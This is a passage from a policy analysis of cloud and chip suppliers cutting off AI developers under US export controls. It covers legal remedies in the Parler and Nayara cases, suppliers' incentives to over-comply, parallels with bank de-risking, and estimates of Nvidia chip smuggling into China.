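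Rothstein had ruled only on whether AWS must restore the service while the case continued, so Parler could still pursue its lawsuit but had to find another host. About a week after the cut-off, its site reappeared with little more than a message from its chief executive, hosted by DDoS-Guard, as Lanxon and Thomson (2021) reported in *Parler reappears, but its full return could take some time*. The network relaunched on 15 February, according to MPR News' *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* (2021), five weeks after the cut-off. At least six large providers had reportedly turned Parler down before a smaller one, SkySilk, accepted it, according to PYMNTS's *Parler drops antitrust suit against Amazon*.

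Finding a new host can also weaken a customer's case. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* predicted that Parler would be unable to appeal the denial of its injunction request once it was back online, because the court would no longer have an emergency to address.

Parler withdrew the federal lawsuit on 2 March and filed a new one in a Washington state court within hours (MyNorthwest, *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court*, 2021). It now argued that it had needed the 30 days to fix the problem or find another host (Engadget, *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state*, 2021). AWS called the claims meritless. Months after the cut-off, the parties were still arguing over which court should hear the case. The dispute moved back to federal court before Rothstein returned it to the state court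 (The Chronicle, *Parler's dispute with Amazon headed back to King County Superior Court*).

An AI developer that denied the breach might have a better case than Parler, which conceded the main point. Suppose a provider suspended a Singaporean company because it wrongly believed that the company's parent was Chinese. A court could examine the corporate records. But if the contract lets the provider act on its own determination, the court might ask only whether the provider made that determination honestly or reasonably. A judge would also hesitate to order a provider to supply compute if BIS might consider that illegal.

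### Nayara Energy v. Microsoft

Nayara Energy, which is 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, operates a large refinery at Vadinar in India. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Employees lost access to Outlook email and the messaging program Teams, and Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

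Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full and could no longer access its own data. It accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). That criticism applies to most enforcement by suppliers, since a company has to interpret a rule before it can comply with it.

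Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a party ask a court for temporary protection when the dispute itself belongs in arbitration. It argued that the suspension violated its contract and had no basis in Indian law. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. At the next hearing, on 30 July, the lawyers told the judge that Microsoft had restored the services (Thyagarajan, 2025, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*).

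Nayara said afterwards that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, WorldECR reported. According to Thyagarajan, however, Nayara withdrew the petition, and the judge left it free to return to court if the problem recurred. The court did not decide whether Microsoft had broken the contract or whether EU sanctions justified the suspension.

Microsoft has not said that it restored service because of the lawsuit. It told reporters that it was committed to its customers and was talking with the EU about continuing service, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but Nayara was also an unusually powerful customer. It owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global, so the Indian government had reason to care about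 the outcome. A small developer could file the same petition but would have far less influence.

It is uncertain how long Nayara was without service. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the cut-off to 28 July, while Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) says only that Microsoft restored the services days after ending them. The interruption lasted at most 12 days, because Microsoft acted after the sanctions of 18 July.

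| | Parler | Nayara |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the cut-off | Less than two days | Apparently none |
| Reasons | Set out in AWS's email | Reportedly EU sanctions |
| Time without service | Five weeks, until it relaunched with a new host | Between two and 12 days |
| Court's response | Refused to restore service, 10 days after Parler sued | No ruling, because Microsoft restored service first |

Parler received more notice and fuller reasons than Nayara, but was offline for much longer. Notice is of little use to a customer that cannot correct a mistake or move elsewhere in time. Many AI developers would need far more than two days to move, because they would have to find another large cluster, transfer their data and adapt their software.

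### Appealing against BIS

A company has more formal rights against the US government than against a supplier, though these rights are weaker than in most areas of American law. Before BIS refuses an export licence, it tells the applicant that it intends to and explains why, as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond. If BIS then refuses the licence, the applicant can appeal within 45 days to the Commerce Department official who oversees the agency, so the final decision stays inside the department.

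A company on the Entity List can ask the government to remove it. The request goes to the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and sometimes the Treasury. The committee needs a majority vote to add a company but a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The company cannot appeal the committee's decision within BIS.

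Customers have little more recourse in court. People harmed by a federal agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that law. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Entity List entry of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. It held that the exemption ruled out an ordinary challenge, leaving only a narrow claim that the agency had plainly exceeded its powers. Companies can also bring constitutional claims, though foreign companies' constitutional rights are limited.

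To challenge the remote access rule's treatment of chips already abroad, a company would probably have to show that BIS's reading of "transfer" was clearly wrong, not just open to argument.

The 2018 Act gives the most protection to companies that BIS wants to fine. BIS must give them notice and a formal hearing before fining them. A cloud provider accused of serving a forbidden customer would therefore get a hearing before paying anything, but the government would not give one to a customer that the provider dropped to avoid such an accusation.

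### When there is no government decision to appeal

All these procedures start with a decision by the government. If a supplier turns a customer away without applying for a licence, BIS has not refused anything. The customer cannot make the supplier apply, and BIS may never learn that the customer exists.

| Who stopped the supply | What the customer can do |
|---|---|
| BIS refuses the supplier's licence application | The supplier can appeal; the customer may have to show that the refusal directly affects it |
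| BIS puts the customer on the Entity List | Ask the review committee for removal |
| BIS privately tells the supplier that it needs a licence | Very little unless the supplier reveals the notice |
| An official pressures the supplier in order to suppress speech | Sue the official under the First Amendment |
| The supplier suspends service on its own judgement | Complain to the supplier or sue under the contract |
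| The supplier refuses a new order on its own judgement | Look for another supplier |

When Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in 2025, Megaspeed had no official procedure for getting off it. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. This listing does the company far more damage, but Megaspeed can submit evidence to a government committee and ask to be removed.

The same problem exists outside the United States. Nayara could challenge its sanctions listing in EU courts, which can annul a listing that lacks evidence. Such a case would test the EU's decision to sanction Nayara, but not Microsoft's decision about which services the sanctions covered.

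A customer could ask BIS whether a proposed arrangement needs a licence, and show a favourable answer to its supplier. This might persuade a supplier that had misread the rule. It would be less likely to persuade one that doubted the customer's account of its ownership, and neither supplier would have to resume service.

### What EU law adds

EU law gives business customers more rights against technology companies than American law does, but the main rules fit a compute cut-off poorly.

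The Digital Services Act requires companies that store information for others, including cloud providers, to give reasons when they restrict a customer. A provider that suspends or ends a service must state the facts and the legal or contractual grounds for its decision. This duty applies only if the provider acted because the information the customer supplied was illegal or broke the provider's terms. A provider would therefore owe reasons to a developer it suspended for storing an illegal model, but probably not to one it suspended for having a Chinese parent company, since the objection would be to the owner.

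The Act also gives users the right to complain and the right to take a dispute to an independent body. These rights apply only against online platforms, which are services that spread users' information to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A cloud company that rents out chips is not a platform in this sense, so its customers have neither right.

The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 requires a service to give a business 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before dropping it entirely. But the regulation covers only search engines and services that connect businesses with consumers, such as app stores and online marketplaces, so it does not cover renting chips to a developer. Even a business that the regulation covers loses the 30 days if the law requires a faster cut-off. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

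The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a cloud customer leave its provider on no more than two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days and then keep the customer's data available for at least another 30. These switching rules do not oblige a provider to keep serving a customer it wants to drop, though a developer with notice of a cut-off could try to use them to recover its models and data.

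Another part of the Data Act may be more useful. It restricts unfair terms about data that one company imposes on another. A term is presumed unfair if it prevents the weaker company from obtaining a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends, and a developer could use this presumption to demand its trained model back. A term is also presumed unfair if it lets the stronger company end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. This presumption is less certain to help, because a compute contract is only partly about data and a provider would call the risk of breaking export controls a serious ground.

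Sanctions law can also weaken the customer's position. EU rules that freeze a company's assets generally protect a business from liability for refusing in good faith to deal with that company, unless the business was negligent. A provider that took reasonable care but read the sanctions too broadly might therefore owe the customer nothing.

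## Why do suppliers refuse more customers than the rule requires?

A supplier risks a large penalty if it serves a forbidden customer, but usually loses only the profit on the sale if it turns away a lawful one. It can therefore be more profitable to refuse even customers who are almost certainly innocent. Refusing customers whom the rule would allow, to avoid the risk of breaking it, is called over-compliance. Sellers of Nvidia's chips reportedly began doing this within days of the remote access rule, and banks have done it for years under anti-money-laundering laws.

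### The chip sellers' refusal

On 26 November 2026 CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia's chips had told neoclouds they could buy none if they rented any of their capacity to Chinese companies. The law is much less strict, requiring a licence only above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (about 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips), and BIS may grant one. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) points out that the sellers' condition is also stricter than Nvidia's own limit of about half of a neocloud's capacity. A neocloud that rented 100 of its 10,000 B300s to a Chinese start-up would be below half the legal threshold and far within Nvidia's limit, but these sellers would stop supplying it.

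Several outlets carried the story, but they all rely on CNBC, which cited two people. Both spoke anonymously because the information was private, according to Hindustan Times. Neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately responded. The coverage names no seller and quotes no written policy, so it is unclear how many sellers have adopted the condition or whether Nvidia asked them to.

The sellers may have had practical reasons for allowing no Chinese business at all. A seller that lets a neocloud do some Chinese business has to keep checking how much it does, whereas a single Chinese customer is enough to show that the neocloud has broken a complete ban. The legal alternative, a licence, was also hard to use at first. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times, in a story republished by CNA, that nobody knew how to apply for one.

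Much of the business that sellers are refusing would need a licence anyway. Tencent, for example, has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If those were all B300s, the deal would be about 450 times the threshold. The condition goes beyond the law mainly for small Chinese customers and for large ones that BIS would have licensed. It may therefore affect many lawful customers but a much smaller share of the compute that Chinese companies rent.

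### Effects on the neoclouds

Some deals collapsed even before CNBC's report. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million contract to rent B300s in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which cites The Information. Moonshot wanted the chips so badly that it had reportedly agreed to pay about 50% upfront ($75 million), when 15% ($22.5 million) is typical.

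Other companies were left with chips they had bought for Chinese customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s for resale, and that Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, linked the increase in these offers directly to the rule. Neoclouds in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers.

The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. These figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for compute, in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rule probably contributed to the drop, but prices were already falling in October, before BIS announced it. Even after the drop, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier, so a neocloud that can find other customers may lose little.

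Neocloud shares also came under pressure, but Singh attributes this to investors' doubts that the AI boom can last (*Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*).

### The break-even point

The incentive to refuse is easiest to see with numbers. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates of any company's costs.

Suppose a supplier would earn a profit of $2 million from a customer, and would pay a penalty of $300 million if the customer turned out to be forbidden. If *p* is the probability of a breach, the expected penalty is *p* × $300 million. The supplier does better to refuse when this exceeds its profit:

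*p* × 300 > 2, so *p* > 2 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.67%

A supplier following this calculation refuses a customer who has a 99% chance of being lawful. At the break-even point, 149 of every 150 customers are lawful, and the penalty for serving the one forbidden customer would equal the $300 million earned from serving all 150.

The example assumes that every breach leads to a penalty, but BIS would first have to discover the breach and show that the supplier had "knowledge" of it. A 1% chance is far below the high probability that would count as knowledge. A supplier can therefore be legally free to serve a customer and still have a financial reason to refuse.

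The rule's presumption of knowledge makes refusal more attractive. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a data centre's customer is forbidden, a 50% chance that BIS would find out, and a 50% chance that it could then show that the supplier knew. The chance of a penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, so the supplier goes ahead. If the data centre won't answer questions about its customers, BIS can presume that the supplier knew. The chance of a penalty then doubles to 1%, and the supplier refuses, even though the customer is no more likely to be forbidden.

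### How large is the penalty really?

The disk-drive maker Seagate paid BIS a $300 million penalty for selling to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS (2023) called it the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. But Seagate had sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives worth over $1.1 billion, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so the penalty was about 27% of those sales. Seagate had also been on notice that the drives were subject to export controls. A supplier whose customer had deceived it would have a much better defence.

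The 2018 export-control law limits most large civil fines to twice the value of the transaction. A $300 million fine would therefore require transactions worth at least $150 million, on which a supplier would probably earn more than $2 million. With a 10% profit margin, it would earn $15 million and break even if the customer had a 5% chance of being guilty (15 ÷ 300). The supplier would still refuse a customer who was 94% likely to be innocent, but would accept one who was 99% likely to be innocent.

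Besides fining a company, BIS can stop it from exporting, and Nvidia can stop supplying a seller or neocloud that embarrasses it. If a seller earns $300 million a year from Nvidia's products, losing them for a year would cost it as much as Seagate's penalty. The break-even point for a $2 million customer would then be about 0.67%, even without a fine.

Suppliers also cannot easily predict how lenient BIS would be. In September 2024, BIS removed the fixed percentage reductions for certain mitigating factors from its penalty guidelines, according to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies*. BIS now has more discretion over each case, and a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation counts against the company. A cautious supplier that cannot calculate the reduction may plan for the full penalty.

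### What moves the break-even point?

The table changes one assumption at a time, and its figures are again illustrative. A safe harbour legally protects a supplier that carried out the required checks.

| Situation | Calculation | Break-even probability of a breach | Lawful customers per violator at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of $2 million, penalty of $300 million | 2 ÷ 300 | 0.67% | 149 |
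| BIS penalises only one breach in five | 2 ÷ 60 | 3.3% | 29 |
| Penalty of $30 million | 2 ÷ 30 | 6.7% | 14 |
| Safe harbour covers nine breaches in ten, after checks costing $0.5 million | (2 − 0.5) ÷ 30 | 5% | 19 |
| Supplier owes $10 million to each lawful customer it refuses | (2 + 10) ÷ (300 + 10) | 3.9% | 25 |

In the last row, refusing a lawful customer costs the supplier $2 million in lost profit plus $10 million in compensation. The $10 million is also in the denominator because the supplier owes no compensation for refusing a customer who was forbidden. Compensation has less effect if refused customers rarely claim it. If only one in ten claimed it successfully, the supplier would pay an average of $1 million per lawful customer refused, and the break-even point would be just under 1%.

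Each change also has a drawback. A smaller penalty gives suppliers less reason to check anyone. A safe harbour with no exceptions would protect a supplier that served a customer it strongly suspected of breaking the rule, so the safe harbour has to exclude suppliers that ignored warning signs.

A low break-even point can be right for the public even if it hurts the customer. The supplier compares its own profit with its own penalty, and ignores both the customer's loss and the harm a breach would do. Suppose the customer would lose $20 million without the compute, and a breach would do $300 million of harm. Refusing a lawful customer then costs $22 million in total, including the supplier's $2 million profit, so refusal is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is above 22 ÷ 300, or about 7.3%. If a breach would do $3.3 billion of harm, the break-even point falls to 0.67%, the same as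 the supplier's. Whether the chip sellers are too cautious therefore depends partly on how dangerous it is for a Chinese company to use the chips, which people can dispute even if they accept the arithmetic.

### Why caution spreads

A supplier also has reason to copy its competitors. Seagate knew, according to O'Melveny, that its rivals had stopped selling to Huawei because of the new rules, and this made it harder for Seagate to argue that it had misunderstood the rules. A chip seller could face the same problem if it keeps supplying neoclouds that have Chinese customers after its competitors have stopped.

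When most sellers refuse a group of customers, the group may also become riskier for the sellers that still serve it. Suppose 1,000 customers look for chips, the rule forbids sales to five of them (0.5%), and most sellers stop serving the whole group. If half of the lawful customers give up but the five forbidden ones keep trying, about 500 customers remain and the forbidden share rises to about 1%. That is above the break-even point of 0.67%, so the remaining sellers have a reason to refuse as well.

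A customer may also have to satisfy several companies in turn. Katten advises lenders to add export-control checks to their decisions on data centre loans, and to expand the conditions that put a borrower in default. If a chip seller, a neocloud and a lender each independently turned away 10% of lawful customers, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would pass all three checks.

A supplier can sometimes charge for the risk instead of refusing. According to Tom's Hardware, one source told CNBC that a proposal would have had Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. But an upfront payment mainly protects a neocloud against losing its customer, and would not help if the neocloud could no longer buy Nvidia's chips.

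### How banks dropped whole classes of customer

Banks provide the best evidence of what happens when governments make private companies check their customers. A bank that fails to guard against money laundering can face an enormous penalty, such as the roughly $1.9 billion HSBC agreed to pay in 2012. Many banks responded to this risk by dropping whole classes of customers instead of assessing each customer, a practice called *de-risking*.

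The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report. It estimated that 80% of them had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. It also estimated that 80% had limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high-risk, because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. Both estimates have a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The law may intend for banks to close suspicious accounts, but these banks were also avoiding customers who would bring more scrutiny.

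Companies that send migrants' earnings home lost access to banking in many countries. In a 2015 World Bank survey of G20 countries, 28% of responding money transfer companies said they could no longer get banking services, as did 45% of their agents. Companies that had lost accounts may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

Charities had similar problems. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents charities, two thirds of a random sample of US nonprofits working abroad reported some difficulty with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37%, about 10% could not open an account, and about 6% had one closed, so counting only closed accounts would have missed most of the trouble.

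De-risking can also hurt companies that nobody suspects. *Broken Relationships*, by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, studied exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost their correspondent banks, the foreign banks that handle international payments for them. Those exporters sold less abroad and made up only part of the loss with domestic sales, so their revenue and employment fell.

Regulation is only part of the explanation. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* of April 2023 identified profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions to turn customers away. The customers most affected were small and medium-sized money transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with few transactions. This fits the break-even calculation, since these customers earn a bank little and cost a lot to check. Lower penalties alone might therefore not bring them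 back, because the bank would still have to pay for the checks.

Banks in Britain closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016–17 and about 343,000 in 2021–22, according to figures released by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks' conduct. More fraud or better detection may explain some of the increase. In a separate review in 2023, the FCA found that banks most often closed accounts for inactivity or because of concerns about financial crime.

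None of this research shows how many of the refused customers were innocent. A bank that drops a whole class of customer never investigates most of them, so neither the bank nor the regulator learns how many were innocent. The same will be true of the neoclouds' Chinese customers unless somebody investigates them after the refusal.

### Notice rules for closed bank accounts

Governments have started to correct de-risking, mostly without reducing the penalties that encourage it. Since 28 April 2026, British banks and other payment companies have had to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account, instead of two months. They must also give a detailed and specific reason and explain how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. These rules apply only to open-ended contracts made from that date, so many existing customers don't benefit.

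The rule also lets a bank close an account sooner if it reasonably suspects serious crime, and the bank must not give reasons if doing so would unlawfully warn a suspect about an investigation. Customers whom a bank wrongly suspects of a crime most need an explanation, but they may get neither notice nor reasons. The rule does more for customers whose accounts the bank considers unprofitable. Compute suppliers would probably demand a similar exception for suspected breaches of export controls, and that exception could cover most of the disputed cut-offs.

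In the United States, President Trump's order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, is mainly aimed at banks that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. It directs regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticising banks, and to look for past refusals of this kind. The order does not give customers a right to notice, and it leaves the penalties for money laundering in place. It therefore does little for a money transfer company that a bank drops because checking it costs too much.

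### How far does the comparison hold?

Compute suppliers, like banks, have an incentive to refuse customers they could legally accept, because they may face heavy penalties for accepting a prohibited customer and usually face none for refusing a permitted one. Both also find it cheaper to judge a customer by its nationality or type of business than to investigate it.

A small money transfer company may not earn a bank enough to cover even a basic review, but a compute supplier can afford to investigate its largest customers. A $1 million investigation would cost less than 1% of the value of a contract like Moonshot's. But a customer renting eight B300s at $7.19 an hour each pays only about $41,000 a month. If the supplier keeps 10% of that as profit, a $10,000 background report would use up more than two months' profit. Over-compliance is therefore likely to be worst for small customers with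 some connection to China, such as a university laboratory or a start-up with a Chinese investor, even though they use the least compute.

Banks also have a middle option that chip suppliers lack. An American bank that suspects a customer can report the suspicion to the government and often keep the account open, and the law protects it from being sued over the report. An exporter that suspects a data centre has to resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships the chips, even if it has told BIS.

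The refusals also differ. International standards tell banks to assess customers individually, so dropping every money transfer company goes against official policy. The remote access rule, by contrast, singles out companies by where they or their parents have their headquarters. The chip sellers extended a distinction that the government had already made, which makes it harder to separate compliance from over-compliance.

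Finally, a customer refused by a cloud provider or chip supplier has fewer alternatives than one refused by a bank. The technology blog Interconnected counted more than 4,000 banks in the United States but only a handful of important cloud companies. It adds that the large clouds already handle demanding compliance work for banks, experience that may help them tell lawful customers from forbidden ones. This is less help to a neocloud that wants to keep a small Chinese customer, because all the companies that could sell the neocloud Nvidia's chips depend on Nvidia, and if one refuses, the others may soon refuse too.

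## Does cutting off supply stop rule-breaking?

Cutting off supply makes rule-breaking slower and more expensive but has not stopped it. By the end of 2025, smugglers had moved restricted chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In October 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly cost about $2.8 million in China and $600,000 abroad, which suggests that the chips were hard to get in China but that some still arrived. A cut-off works best against a customer that rents its compute and can't find another provider, and does little against a developer that owns its chips.

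### Kraakman's four conditions

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold private parties responsible for an offence they did not commit but could have prevented by refusing to cooperate. He called this gatekeeper liability. An accountant, for example, can decline to approve false accounts.

Kraakman set four conditions for using it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full:

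1. The misconduct is serious, and "practicable penalties cannot deter" it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

He also counted the costs to innocent third parties. For compute, these fall mainly on the lawful customers whom cautious suppliers refuse.

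Whether direct penalties work depends on where the customer is. US courts cannot easily punish a developer in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal. Even so, the threat of US sanctions leads many Chinese technology companies to avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard. A court can reach the staff and property of a developer in California, so the case for a gatekeeper is weaker there.

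The second condition holds for hyperscalers, neoclouds and chipmakers alike, since they all earn money from the customers they are supposed to refuse.

The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. A hyperscaler can stop a customer's work at once, but the customer may have an account with a competitor. Each neocloud has less power, because a customer it turns away can try another. Nvidia has more power over buyers than any neocloud does, because its best chips have few substitutes, but it loses control of each chip on delivery.

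Carlos Cortés, of the Center for Freedom of Expression at Palermo University in Buenos Aires, saw the same problem when he applied Kraakman's conditions to online piracy. When a site starts policing copyright, pirates are the first users to leave. They find other channels, while the restrictions remain for everyone else.

Hyperscalers can detect rule-breaking most easily. A small neocloud has fewer people to check its customers, and a chipmaker depends on data centres to find out who uses its chips. Hyperscalers therefore come closest to meeting all four conditions, but only for customers who cannot get compute elsewhere.

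Having several gatekeepers does not necessarily solve the problem. Tuch (2017) points out in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that when several work on one transaction, gaps can open between their checks. An AI chip may pass through a chipmaker, a server maker, a reseller and a data centre, and each can assume that another has investigated the buyer.

### How restricted chips reach China

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that servers containing about $2.5 billion of chips went through a company in Southeast Asia, but nobody has accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). Authorities arrested Liaw and an alleged fixer, while the third defendant remained a fugitive, according to the Justice Department's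 announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations (Nonpro Archive, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

Epoch AI notes that prosecutors specify only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, though they allege that most of the rest were diverted too.

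If the charges are true, people inside a supplier arranged the sales that its checks should have stopped. Kraakman's third condition requires gatekeepers who both can and will prevent misconduct. A company that wants to obey the law may still fail this condition if one of its founders is working to evade it.

Other alleged smugglers deceived suppliers from outside. A New York marketing executive allegedly sent a message seeking partners to move Nvidia chips to China, possibly through a fake front company, according to court records described in Fortune (2026). Within half an hour, his business partner allegedly told him to delete every mention of China. In an earlier case, a Tampa front company called Janford Realtor allegedly bought chips for Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) reports that two exports got through, including 400 Nvidia A100s, and that law enforcement disrupted two more shipments.

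In addition to monitoring by suppliers, US authorities have hidden location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, according to a Reuters report summarized in Crouse (2025), *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*.

A supplier's inspection does not always help, either. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips in its tally of alleged smuggling.

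### How many chips get through?

Researchers can trace only a small part of the trade in restricted chips directly. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often a small item in a much larger contract.

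C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it almost certainly missed most of the trade. Its method shows routes better than volumes. In earlier work for the New York Times, for example, C4ADS identified a Vietnamese company that imported servers, apparently containing restricted chips, from Taiwan and sent similar hardware to Beijing.

Epoch AI estimated the total using two methods. The first starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted on the way to lawful buyers. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two produced the median estimate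 of 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

The two results are close, but both involve a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diversion becomes known, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The lowest rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. Megaspeed's share is based on reports that it imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia catalogued at its sites. It is uncertain how many of those chips, if any, went to China.

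Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates add less support than they seem to, because ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's second method relies heavily on CNAS.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for six clusters of 48,000 H100s, each able to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 60 days. But much of this compute is probably scattered. Sellers told journalists about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and in one case 2,000. A few hundred chips are useful to a university or start-up but far too few to train a leading model.

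These estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they do not measure the effect of Nvidia's 2026 restrictions or the remote access rule. They also exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and the rule was meant mainly to restrict such rentals.

### What the price gap shows

The premium Chinese buyers pay for B300s is more recent evidence. If they could import the chips freely, they would pay roughly what everyone else pays. The premium reflects the smugglers' costs and risks, and how badly buyers want scarce chips.

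| When | Price of a B300 server in China | Price elsewhere | Ratio | Share of shipments a smuggler could lose and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | 12% |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | 45% |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 | 79% |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6 | 80–83% |

The first two rows come from the Reuters story in The Standard, with the 2025 price converted from about 4 million yuan. The last row uses figures from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), which also reports asking prices as high as $3.4 million.

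In late 2025, three years after the controls began, a B300 server cost only about 14% more in China than in the United States, so cutting off supply was evidently having little effect on the price. By October 2026, servers cost about five times as much in China as abroad.

The final column shows why a high price does not necessarily mean that enforcement is working. A smuggler who buys a server for $600,000 and sells it for $2.8 million can lose 1 − (600,000 ÷ 2,800,000), or about 79%, of his shipments before he loses money. In late 2025 he would have broken even at only 12%. These figures leave out transport, middlemen and the risk of prison, so the real ones are lower, but the pattern holds. Stricter enforcement raises the price, and the higher price pays for more elaborate smuggling. One trader said that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month, according to Hindustan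 Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

Supplier enforcement was one of several causes of the price rise. Reuters' sources linked the jump in early 2026 to Liaw's prosecution. Demand was also growing. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese AI models' share of worldwide usage, measured in units of text, rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Most of the price increase came before the remote access rule took effect, though some coincided with Nvidia removing Asian buyers from its approved list.

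Rents may be better evidence of the rule's effect. The price of renting a B300 in China has risen almost 10% since mid-November, according to the Taiwanese journalist 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), while American rents have fallen. Rents would move this way if the rule were pushing compute from Chinese customers to others. However, the Chinese figure comes from a single reseller, and American rents were already falling before the rule.

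Many of the prices are also asking prices rather than prices from completed sales. *倒卖B300*, an article in the business magazine Caijing, reports October quotes in Shenzhen of more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million). It also describes a middleman who spent two months looking for B300s there without completing a deal. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying, and found that they were all middlemen too. A high quote from someone with no server to sell is evidence of demand but not of supply.

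The price outside China is also uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which would reduce the November ratio to between 2.5 and 4.
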